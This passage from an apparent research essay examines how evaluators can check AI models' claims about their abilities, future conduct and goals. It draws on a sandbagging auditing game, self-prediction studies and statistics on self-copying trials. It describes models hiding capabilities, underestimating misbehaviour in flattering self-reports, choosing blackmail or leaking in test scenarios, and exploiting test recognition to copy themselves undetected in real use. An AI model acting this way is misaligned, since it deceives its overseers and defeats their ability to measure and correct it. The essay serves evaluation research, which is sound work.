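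| Yew | The small Llama model, padded with layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

Cedar's mistakes looked ordinary. For example, it counted 8 musical instruments in a list of someone's possessions when the right answer was 11, as a small model might. Oak's "password" was a slight change in the layout of the text describing its tools. With the usual layout, Oak tended to send commands in the wrong format, so they did not run.

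In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged only one of the five correctly. It caught Oak but accused all three benign models, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was also hiding capabilities. The team relied heavily on prompting and tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. It assumed such text would not help an honest model, but it often did, and Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew, a benign model. The team had also expected the models to be more capable than the small Llama model it used as a reference, so Yew's poor results looked suspicious.

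In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For a given test, it took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem that the suspect found hard, trained the suspect on this transcript many times, and kept the version whose score rose most. Cedar's scores rose sharply, by roughly as much as it had been sandbagging. The team now identified Cedar and cleared Maple, but it also cleared Oak because it ran out of time to train that model on the hacking exercises. The team finished with two out of five right. When the researchers ran that training afterwards, Oak's score on the exercises rose by about 35 points.

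A single correct demonstration therefore recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. It was a less reliable way to distinguish them from the benign models, because those could improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to accuse it. The small reference model, which the team knew to be benign, gained 10 points on a reasoning test.

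Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. To measure how dangerous models are before release, a developer can train every model on good demonstrations without knowing whether any low score was deliberate. They recommend this for the short term, but it will not always be feasible, since nobody may be able to demonstrate a good solution to an open-ended research task. They also warn that some models might resist elicitation, which would make a score that stays flat after training weaker evidence of inability.

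The experiment was small, with one blue team and two sandbagging models in the main game, both built from the same Llama model, so "two out of five" is not an estimate of how often auditors would succeed. The credences may also be too extreme, because winning required at least 90% for each sandbagging model and at most 50% for each benign one. The red team trained Cedar and Oak specifically to escape notice, and accidental sandbagging might be easier to spot, so the detection results may be too pessimistic. The elicitation results may be too optimistic, because a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model does for its own reasons.

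### Whether training revealed the ability or taught it

The rise in Oak's score on the hacking exercises is ambiguous, even though the researchers knew what it was hiding. The password raised the score by 13 points, whereas training raised it by about 35. An evaluator without the password would have seen only the larger rise. Removing the red team's lock can't account for the other 22 points or so. Training may have taught Oak something, or it may have brought out an ability that the original Llama model also had but did not normally show.

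Li and Liu call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within the model's practical reach more probable, and creation if it brings new behaviours within reach. A large gain does not show which has happened. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets how strongly the training penalises departures from the original model. Suppose a model produces a correct solution once in a thousand attempts, correct answers earn one point more than incorrect ones, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability goes from 0.1% to about 96%. The score has gone from almost nothing to almost perfect, although the training only made an existing behaviour more common.

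If the old probability is zero, the formula leaves it at zero. But language models give some probability to nearly every string of text, so almost anything would count as an existing ability under a strict test of possibility. Li and Liu instead ask what the model can produce within a limited budget, but they don't offer a single way of measuring this. Whether training revealed an ability therefore depends partly on the budget the evaluator chose beforehand.

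Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, suggest measuring how much information the training had to supply. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher records how surprising it finds the correct answer, in bits. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits, and an answer it is certain of costs none. Their measure is

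EDL = S − nL,

where S is the total surprise over n training examples and L is the finished model's average surprise on new ones.

Two models might start by guessing on four-option questions and end up answering perfectly, so that L is zero for both. One gets everything right after a single example, so its EDL is 2 bits. The other improves steadily over a hundred examples, with an average surprise of 1 bit per example, so its EDL is 100 bits. Their scores are the same before and after training, but the first model seems much more likely to have already had the ability.

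### Controls that help to tell the difference

This is why evaluators should use very few demonstrations. One example may be enough to show a model which of its existing skills to use. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows which kind of answer is wanted. *Bits That Count* reports that when training elicits an ability the model already has, a few bits of information in one example can often unlock a large share of the model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers recovered up to half of a performance gap by training only 10 to 100 of a model's adjustable values, chosen at random. So few values seem unlikely to store a general skill at hacking.

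One demonstration can still teach a narrow skill. After a single example, most of the models in the auditing game scored almost perfectly at tic-tac-toe. Their opponent always replied the same way, so a model only had to repeat the moves it had seen. A demonstration can also teach the format of an answer. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, because models usually pick up a format quickly and this can look like a gain in ability. For example, Oak's commands were malformed, but the red team noted that less strict software might have accepted them.

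Testing on problems that were not in the demonstrations guards against memorised solutions. Improvement on a different kind of task is stronger evidence that the model already had the ability. Training Cedar on one science transcript raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. A science question presumably teaches very little about hacking, so Cedar seems to have had that ability already. But the benign reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test after training on a programming transcript, so some transfer is normal. Oak, which was sandbagging on only one kind of task, showed almost no transfer, so a lack of transfer doesn't rule out sandbagging.

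Evaluators can use a benign model to estimate how much training alone should improve performance. They train it and the suspect model on the same demonstrations, then check whether the suspect improves far more. This comparison is weaker when models respond differently to the same training, and the blue team was comparing models of very different sizes. An earlier version of the suspect would be a better comparison, if one exists from before any sandbagging could have started.

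Another approach is to switch off parts of the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that switching off certain attention heads, components that let a model relate different parts of a text to each other, raised sandbagged scores and barely changed performance under honest conditions. Switching off a component doesn't give the model any solutions, so teaching is an unlikely explanation for the higher scores. An evaluator who tried many combinations of components would still have to allow for some raising scores by chance.

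### How much a rise should raise suspicion

Even a sensitive test can produce mostly false accusations if few claims are false. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 models say "I cannot" and 5% of them already have the ability. Elicitation raises the scores of 95% of those 100 models, which is 95 models. It also raises the scores of 20% of the 1,900 that lack the ability, which is 380 models, because the training teaches them something.

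| | Score rises | No rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim was false | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Claim was true | 380 | 1,520 | 1,900 |
| Total | 475 | 1,525 | 2,000 |

Of the 475 models whose scores rise, 95 (20%) had made a false claim. That is four times the 5% rate among all 2,000 models, but four out of five models with a rise told the truth. A flat score is more informative here, since only 5 of the 1,525 models without a rise (0.3%) had made a false claim. This result assumes that elicitation raises the scores of 95% of the models that make false claims, a share that would be lower if some models could resist elicitation.

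If better controls meant that only 2% of honest models improved, rather than 20%, just 38 honest models would show a rise, and the chance that a rise indicates a false claim would go up to 71%. That chance also depends on the share of all claims that are false. If half were false, the chance would be 83% even without better controls. Nobody has a reliable figure for this share, which depends on how often models sandbag without prompting.

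The size of the gain also matters. The table counts gains of 2 points and 40 points as the same result, but a 40-point gain after one demonstration, on problems unlike the one demonstrated, is much harder to explain as the model learning the skill from that demonstration.

### A false claim that may still be honest

If the controls convince the evaluator that the model could solve the exercises all along, then its claim that it could not was false. The claim was still an honest error if the model did not know it had the ability.

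Models can underperform without intending to. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model might also never have produced a correct solution under ordinary prompts, and so have had no evidence that it could. Unintended underperformance may explain some of the benign models' gains in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the original models may have been performing below their full ability on some tests before the red team changed them. It would be a mistake to treat such a gain as evidence of sandbagging, but the gain could still show that a model was wrong when it said "I cannot".

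Oak gave something close to a real-life version of statement A. When the red team asked whether it was underperforming on purpose, it consistently claimed to be trying its hardest and making honest mistakes. The researchers had the password, so they knew it could do better, but they did not know whether Oak believed its own answer. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate a weaker one may give it a reflex to underperform without any understanding that it is holding back. Detectors that read a model's internal activity might provide evidence about what it believes, but they need separate treatment.

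A developer can add safeguards without settling this question, but anyone judging whether the model broke a rule against deception has to consider what it could have known about its abilities when it made the claim.

### What models predict about their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, compared models' predictions of their own success at tasks with their actual results. In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 programming problems and separately attempted them. Every model was overconfident, solving fewer problems than its estimates predicted.

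Most of the models could still tell easier problems from harder ones better than chance. Barkan and colleagues measured this by how well each model's estimates separated the problems it solved from the ones it failed. If you pick one problem of each kind at random, a model that can't tell them apart gives the solved one the higher estimate half the time. An overconfident model can still do better than that. If it adds 30 points to every estimate, for example, it will be far too optimistic but will still rank the problems correctly.

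In the second experiment, models received nine successive offers to solve a programming problem, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve about half of them. All the models remained overconfident even after seeing their failures. Some, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to turn down more offers and made more money, while GPT 4.1 barely changed.

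In the third experiment, models updated their estimates as they worked through long programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they progressed, and models that reason before answering did no better than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and Barkan and colleagues warn that self-prediction could improve quickly in later models.

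Overconfidence could also reveal that a model is sandbagging. Suppose a model wants to score 40% on a test of 100 questions and believes it has an 80% chance of getting each one right. It will try to answer 50 questions correctly and deliberately get the rest wrong. If its true chance is 50%, it will score only about 25%. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would undershoot their targets by enough for evaluators to notice. This applies much less to a model like Cedar, which imitated a weaker model instead of aiming for a particular score, and so needed no estimate of its own ability.

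If models generally overrate themselves, a sincere "I cannot" goes against their usual bias. Before any elicitation, an evaluator therefore seems to have some reason to believe a denial of ability more readily than a claim of ability. If elicitation then shows that the denial was false, honest underestimation seems a somewhat less likely explanation, and a stock phrase or strategic misreporting becomes more likely.

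I wouldn't put much weight on either point. Models that overestimate their ability on average can still underestimate it on particular problems, and these models were far from perfect at telling the two kinds of problem apart. The experiments covered ordinary programming, but training models to refuse hacking requests could easily make them deny hacking skills as well. Barkan and colleagues also asked models how they would do under normal conditions, whereas elicitation shows what they can do after further training. A model could overestimate its ordinary performance and still fail to predict what it could do after one demonstration.

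A model's stated confidence may also differ from the confidence it acts on. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions about which offers to accept fitted their stated estimates fairly well. An evaluator could test statement A the same way, by offering the model a reward for each exercise it solves and a penalty for each failure, and making the same offers on ordinary programming problems of similar difficulty. If the model says it can't solve the exercises but keeps accepting the offers on them, its choices contradict its denial. If it declines those offers but overrates itself on the ordinary problems, its denial is inconsistent with how it usually judges itself and deserves a closer look. That pattern could still come from training to refuse such requests, and a model trying to deceive the evaluator could decline the offers to keep its story consistent.

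## Claims about future conduct and what later behaviour shows

An evaluator who doubts statement B, "I would not copy myself to another server if I had the chance", can give the model many chances to copy itself and count how often it does. She can also ask the model to forecast its behaviour and check how accurate such forecasts usually are. Both methods can give her some evidence of how often the model would copy itself in a given kind of situation, but they cannot show what it would have done on an occasion that never arose, for the same reasons that counterfactual conditionals are hard to judge.

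### What a clean record can show

Suppose the model never copies itself in n independent trials. If its true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly

p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1%.

The chance that the rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it depends partly on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand, for example from tests of similar models. Rates above the 1% bound would make her result surprising, but a rate of 0.1% would not. A model that copies itself once in a thousand opportunities passes 300 trials about 74% of the time. If the same situation then comes up 100,000 times in use, the model will copy itself about 100 times.

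The evaluator would need 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%, and 300,000 to lower it to one in 100,000. Running that many trials may be practical for a short question, but much less so for a long task in which the model uses tools for hours.

A single copying refutes "I would never do that", although it says little about the rate, since one event in 300 trials is compatible with rates up to about 1.6%. If the model has instead given a number, such as "fewer than one run in 100", the evaluator has to work out how likely her count would be if that number were right. She should then expect an average of at most three copyings in 300 trials. At a rate of exactly 1%, she would see five or more nearly 20% of the time and ten or more about 0.1% of the time, so five copyings are weak evidence against the forecast and ten are strong evidence.

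All of these figures assume that the trials are independent. An evaluator who runs ten scenarios thirty times each has 300 trials, but if the model's choice depends almost entirely on the scenario, she has learned about only ten situations. If the model never copies itself in those ten, the upper bound on the share of scenarios in which it would is about 26%. Writing new scenarios is therefore often more useful than repeating old ones.

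### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness reduces the number of trials that count. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, those trials reveal nothing about what it does elsewhere. The bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × q),

where q is the share of trials that could have revealed the behaviour. If the model recognises nine trials in ten, q is 0.1, and 300 clean trials leave a bound of about 10%, the same as 30 trials would.

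A model could exploit this gap without an elaborate plan. If it copies itself in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, never does so in a test it recognises, and fails to recognise 30 of the 300 trials as tests, it has about a 21% chance of passing all 300 without copying itself. It would then copy itself about 5,000 times in 100,000 real uses.

The evaluator rarely knows how often the model recognises a test. She can count how often its written reasoning mentions one, but the model may recognise a test without writing that down. If she asks afterwards whether it noticed, its answer is another self-report. She can also run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model's behaviour changes, the signs affect it. If it doesn't, the model may have recognised the test in both versions or in neither.

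In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised tests of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. For this reason, some 2026 results in which models never misbehaved are hard to interpret. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, gave models scenarios in which they could blackmail someone, leak a company's secrets or leave a person to die. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did none of these things in 480 runs at each of two settings. Taken at face value, these results put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of such behaviour at each setting. Other models let the person die in up to 85% of runs under some conditions, so the scenarios can elicit such behaviour.

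The two newer models may be safer, or they may have recognised the scenarios, which Anthropic had published in 2025 and which a model could have read about in training. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods cannot detect evaluation awareness and that a rate of zero could reflect recognition of the test. The result therefore supports a low rate only to the extent that separate evidence shows the models did not notice they were being tested.

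Records of real use avoid much of this problem because the opportunities are real, even if the model believes otherwise. The same formula applies, with q as the share of copying incidents that the developer's monitoring would catch. If it would catch half of them, 100,000 opportunities without an alarm give a bound of about 0.006%. But this evidence arrives only after release, when copying can already do harm. A model that mistakes real situations for tests may also behave better than it would once it learned they were real.

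### When the model changes between the statement and the act

A developer may update a model after it makes statement B but before it has a chance to copy itself. The later conduct then comes from different parameters than the ones "I would not" was about. Whether or not the updated model copies itself, its conduct is not by itself evidence of whether the earlier version's forecast was correct.

A smaller change, such as switching reasoning on or off, can also alter a model's behaviour, so Blandfort and Pawar treat the same model under each setting as a separate entry. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its record in one safety test, but with reasoning off it refused the same question. In a chat window, where a model answers at once, an evaluator who asks about its conduct may be asking about a configuration that no customer will use for long tasks.

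Training meant to improve a model's knowledge of itself can change the behaviour the model describes. Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on records of its own tendency to answer yes regardless of the question. The training shifted this tendency by about 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3, about 12 in Qwen 2.5, and 4 or 5 in the other two. A model could therefore have learned its record perfectly and still have described how it behaved before the training.

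Clean trials can be added up across versions only if every version has the same rate. In that case, ten versions with 300 clean trials each make 3,000 trials, which puts the bound at 0.1%. If the last update raised the rate, the first 2,700 trials are about models that are no longer in use, and the last 300 support a bound of 1%. A developer who keeps a copy of the version that made a statement can at least test later whether the statement was accurate at the time.

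### Asking models to predict their own conduct

Testing is slow and covers few situations, so it would be very useful if models could reliably forecast their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by comparing predicted rates with measured ones. Between June and August 2026, they ran six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the larger models both with and without a low level of reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

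Each of the researchers' nine evaluations covers many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers questions in that subject correctly, a user insists that another answer is right, and the researchers measure how often the model changes its answer. They then ask the model in how many of 100 such situations it would do so. A model that predicts its own behaviour well would give higher numbers for the subjects in which it changes its answer more often.

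The main score for the forecasts is correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and measured rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A forecast that is too low everywhere can still have a high correlation if it puts the conditions in the right order. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0.

| What the evaluation measures | Direct question about itself | Shown the exact test items | Same items, asked about AI agents in general |
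|---|---|---|---|
| Different decisions for applicants of different age, sex or race | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Giving up a correct answer when a user objects | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
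| Handing such a customer over to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| Blackmail, leaking or leaving someone to die | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| **Average** | **+0.04** | **+0.24** | **+0.28** |

When a model had only a description of the situation, its forecasts were almost unrelated to its behaviour, with an average correlation of +0.04. Showing it the exact test items raised this to +0.24. But this increase need not reflect self-knowledge, because when the researchers showed the same items and asked what capable AI agents in general would do, the answers predicted the model's behaviour about as well, at +0.28 (last column). The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance.

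Other comparisons gave the same result. The average of other models' self-reports predicted a model's behaviour better (+0.35) than its own self-report did. This comparison is a little unfair, since averaging several forecasts removes some of the noise in each. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers, which had a correlation of +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. The gap should have been much wider if the answers had drawn on private information about each model.

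Models had no special advantage in predicting their behaviour from their own records. When a model saw its measured rates for some conditions, its predictions for the remaining conditions had a correlation of +0.19 with the actual rates. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 using the same records. The most accurate predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of +0.53 with the behaviour of the model in question.

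On the exam questions, the models behave so similarly that self-knowledge can add little to predictions. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation there is specific to a model. For breaking the airline's rules, the figure is about 97%, yet the models were still poor at predicting themselves. Those forecasts were harder because the model saw only the start of a long exchange with a customer and had to guess the rest.

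The study does leave room for a little self-knowledge. Forecasts made with the exact items contained some information that the other models' behaviour did not, with a correlation of +0.12 after allowing for that behaviour. This information could instead come from reading the items in a way that the other models did not. The larger models were no better than the smaller ones at direct self-report, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement. Many individual correlations also rest on few conditions, some on only seven.

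The forbidden-tool evaluation is particularly relevant to B. Every model in the study said it would not use the forbidden tool in any of the situations. Three never used it in the conditions tested, while the others used it in about 42% of cases on average. A denial that both safe and unsafe models give cannot help an evaluator tell them apart. If an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would copy itself, and the model would say "I would not" either way, its denial should leave that estimate at 20%.

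### Lower numbers for "you" than for "AI agents"

Asking about the model itself did consistently shift answers in a flattering direction. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher rates. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, and they treat it as descriptive.

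A flattering answer can be the more accurate one. When the question was how often a model would choose a wrong answer for extra points, forecasts about AI agents in general were 31 points too high on average, while the models' forecasts about themselves were only 2 points too low. But on most of the other harmful behaviours, the models' forecasts about themselves were clearly too favourable. For blackmail, leaking and leaving someone to die, they were 33 points too low, compared with 17 points too low for forecasts about agents in general.

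There are at least two explanations for this. The models may lack an accurate representation of their own behaviour and repeat the favourable description of AI assistants that they learned in training. Or they may represent their likely behaviour more accurately but describe it too favourably. Blandfort and Pawar say they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, and their extra experiments give some support to each.

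One of these used a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The researchers asked each model how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, without asking which ones, then repeated the question with the sensitive behaviour added. If the average count rises from 2.1 to 2.4, the implied rate for the sensitive behaviour is 30%, although the model has never admitted to it. If models knew their rates and were hiding them, this method might have revealed them. Across six models and four evaluations, however, the estimates did not correlate with the models' behaviour. This suggests that the models don't know their rates, though a model could also understate the count.

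In another experiment, some models forecast fairly high rates of the behaviour when the question described the points test vaguely. After the researchers explained that the behaviour consisted of picking a wrong answer to earn points, one Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to zero, and one DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%. These drops are harder to explain by ignorance alone, because the models had more information when they gave the lower forecasts. This could be an attempt to look good to the listener, but a reflexive response to words suggesting misconduct would have the same effect.

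The wording of the answers suggests that a model might treat the question as one about what it intends to do and answer sincerely, even though the evaluator takes the answer as a forecast. When Blandfort and Pawar varied the phrasing, 72% of the answers to a "would you" question were exactly zero, compared with 49% for the same question about AI agents. Models asked about themselves tended to state a policy ("I would not"), while the general question produced estimates of frequency. This is close to Anscombe's distinction between expressing an intention and making a prediction. A sincere statement of intention would still be wrong as a forecast, and a developer who relied on it would face the same risk.

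The flattering shift therefore does not measure how often models strategically misreport. An evaluator can partly correct for it by also asking the general question, whose answers were at least as accurate and usually less favourable. If a similar model has taken the relevant test, that model's measured behaviour is probably a better guide than either answer.

### Experiments that found more self-knowledge

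Some earlier experiments were more encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, first posted in 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers. They also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and found that the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. They took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider with the same training data lacks. Their method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

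In *Tell Me About Yourself*, first posted in January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risky financial choices or writing insecure code. The examples never described the habit, but the trained models could describe it. A model trained to write insecure code said that its code was insecure. It seems hard to explain this answer as drawn from general ideas about AI assistants, because assistants are not supposed to write insecure code.

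Blandfort and Pawar repeated the first kind of training. They gave four models 30,000 examples, each pairing a prompt with a question about the model's own reply, such as what the second word would be. Accuracy on new categories of prompt rose from 46% to 74% for Llama 3.3 and from 34% to 70% for one Qwen model. But the same models hardly improved at forecasting how often they would misbehave across situations. Llama's average correlation for direct self-reports went from +0.18 to +0.19.

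Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer it will give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. The model's adjustable values also determine a rate across many situations, but no single run of the model needs to represent that rate. Training can teach the model a fact about one family of situations, as a person might memorise a statistic, but there is little reason for this to carry over to other families.

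If that is right, a model may be able to predict what it is about to do when it has access to an open server, but not how often it would copy itself over the next year. Betley and colleagues' result may fall between these two cases, since one strong habit that appears throughout the training examples is much simpler than an account of which situations bring out which behaviour. Their result is a reason to keep asking models about unusual habits. An admission such as "I do copy myself when I can" would be more informative than another denial, because models rarely make such admissions.

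### Stated preferences and later choices

A developer could also ask a model what it prefers and treat the answer as a clue to how it will behave. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. The two can differ in AI systems as well.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five leading models. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and ranked the recipients by its choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models for advice on behalf of a user deciding where to donate. The advice closely matched the models' own preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

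The preferences had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks with tools, including hacking exercises, preferences made no detectable difference. Slama and colleagues point out that this part of the study was too small to detect weak effects, since it used only ten recipients for each model.

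The strong result on advice may partly reflect how similar the two questions were. Someone who names the charity she prefers has nearly answered which one she would recommend, but is much further from showing that she would work harder on its behalf. The refusals also show that stated reasons have limits, since some models that refused to answer a question called it cheating, although the pattern of refusals suggested that the real reason was the recipient.

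Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked at effort more directly. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which was which. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

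The models could do better, since their entries won 76.8% of comparisons when the researchers added an explicit appeal for effort. They also responded to one kind of consequence. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no stated consequence, which Zhou and Ackerman note resembles sandbagging. A model's ranking of outcomes was therefore a poor guide to its effort, although the stakes could still affect its work.

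The gap also appears when models describe the trade-offs behind their decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose patients and, separately, to estimate how likely each patient was to be ill. From the two answers, they could infer how much weight the model gave to each kind of error. For example, if a model must answer "ill" or "healthy" and says "ill" whenever it puts the chance of illness above 20%, it is behaving as though missing an illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. If it claims to weigh the two errors equally, its description is wrong. They found that all the models they tested had trouble describing the trade-offs that best explained their own decisions.

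These findings give evaluators less reason to be reassured by statements like B, and also less reason to be alarmed by some other statements. A model that says it would rather not be replaced has not shown that it would try to prevent its replacement. In both cases the evaluator has to look for the behaviour itself.

### The same conversation and separate conversations

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between what models say about themselves and what they do, at least under some conditions. They gave eleven models questionnaires about specific behaviours and then a task that tested each one. The behaviours were risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and unconscious-style bias in sorting words. They ran each model under many combinations of settings and instructions, and checked whether it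 behaved differently in the runs where it had described itself differently.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour for the first three tasks was +0.40. Similar questionnaires predict human behaviour about equally well. Standard personality questions, which ask about broad traits such as agreeableness, did not predict behaviour. An evaluator interested in copying should therefore ask about copying under specified conditions rather than whether the model is generally cautious.

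The models could see their earlier answers during the task, however, so they may just have been continuing in the same vein. Kocielnik and colleagues checked this by moving the task to a new conversation with the same settings:

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
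| Bias in sorting words | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The link between self-reports and behaviour largely survived for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly stable across conversations, but their behaviour changed once the questionnaire was gone, which suggests that the questionnaire had been influencing it. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3, still showed a clear positive link overall. Assigning the models detailed personas made their self-descriptions more consistent but did not restore the link.

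In both settings, a model gave more stereotyped answers in runs where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Its statements therefore helped predict its behaviour, but an evaluator who believed them would have expected fewer stereotyped answers, so whether a self-report predicts behaviour should be assessed separately from whether it is true.

For B, Kocielnik and colleagues' comparison suggests that an evaluator should ask the question and present the opportunity in separate conversations. A model that has just generated "I would not copy myself" may refrain from copying itself partly because that sentence is still in its context. A developer might even use this effect by having a model restate its intentions at the start of every task. Tests would then have to include the same restatement to match the conditions of use.

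### Whether the results conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they compared the answers with.

| Study | What the model reports | What the report should match | Is another model's report or forecast used as a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of its next answer | That answer | Yes |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it would do something | Measured rates in different situations | Yes |
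| Slama and colleagues | Which recipients it prefers | Its advice, refusals and accuracy | No |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Its intentions and attitudes | Its behaviour under different settings | No |

The last column matters because a self-report can be correct without coming from self-knowledge. If models share many preferences, one model's ranking of charities might predict another model's advice nearly as well as that other model's own ranking does. The ranking would still be useful for predicting advice, but the developer would have learned about AI models in general and could have asked any of them.

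Llama 3.3 did well in one study of self-reports and badly in another. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, its self-reports had a correlation of +0.66 with its behaviour across separate conversations. In Blandfort and Pawar's, its direct self-reports scored +0.01. The first figure measures whether the model's statements and conduct shift together when somebody changes its settings or instructions. For instance, an instruction to be careful could make it both describe itself as careful and act carefully. The second measures whether its self-reports correctly identify the situations that bring out its bad behaviour, which a model can fail to do even if it follows instructions consistently.

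If a model's self-reports change along with its behaviour across conversations, even for only a few behaviours, then it is too strong to say that self-reports contain nothing about the particular model. One way to settle this would be to give two models, such as Llama and Claude, the same settings and instructions, then use each model's questionnaire answers to predict the other's behaviour. If Llama's answers predicted Claude's behaviour as well as Llama's own, the instructions would probably explain the link between answers and behaviour. If they predicted Claude's behaviour much less well, the answers would contain something specific to Llama.

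Blandfort and Pawar's design is the closest match for statement B, because the evaluator wants to know about a situation the model has not yet encountered. But the behaviour they studied was often common, and they asked for whole-number percentages. For a model that copies itself once in a thousand opportunities, the most accurate whole-number answer is zero. An evaluator concerned with rare events therefore has to ask for a finer estimate and run enough trials to check it.

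## Claims about intentions and what evidence of belief shows

Statement C was "I have no goal beyond this task." Elicitation doesn't test it, because getting a model to perform better doesn't show what its goals are. Later conduct helps only a little, because unexpected actions may come from a habit or a misread instruction, and a model that behaves well may have a goal it has not yet had a chance to pursue. To decide whether C was strategic misreporting, an evaluator has to find out what the model believed when it made the statement.

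A model can be wrong about its own goals. It might pursue a further goal without representing that it does, in which case C is false but an honest error. Cooney, Africa and Irving think it is likely possible to train such a model (*Did you lie?*, 2026). A model might also wrongly believe that it has a secret goal, and C would then be true but insincere. Even a perfect lie detector would show the evaluator only whether the model believed what it said, and she would still have to look for the goal by other means.

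### One action and two unknowns

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers cannot yet show whether a lie detector for AI systems works. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. The label "strategically deceptive" is a claim about what the model believed and wanted, and Smith and colleagues think both are hard to establish.

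They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Someone who knows two of the three things, an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, can often work out the third. If a dog wants food and runs to a cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. This inference works because people know roughly what dogs want. People are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model, and many combinations of the two fit the same action. A model might say C because it wants to stay in use and believes that admitting to a goal would get it retrained. It might also say C because it wants to answer accurately and believes it has no further goal.

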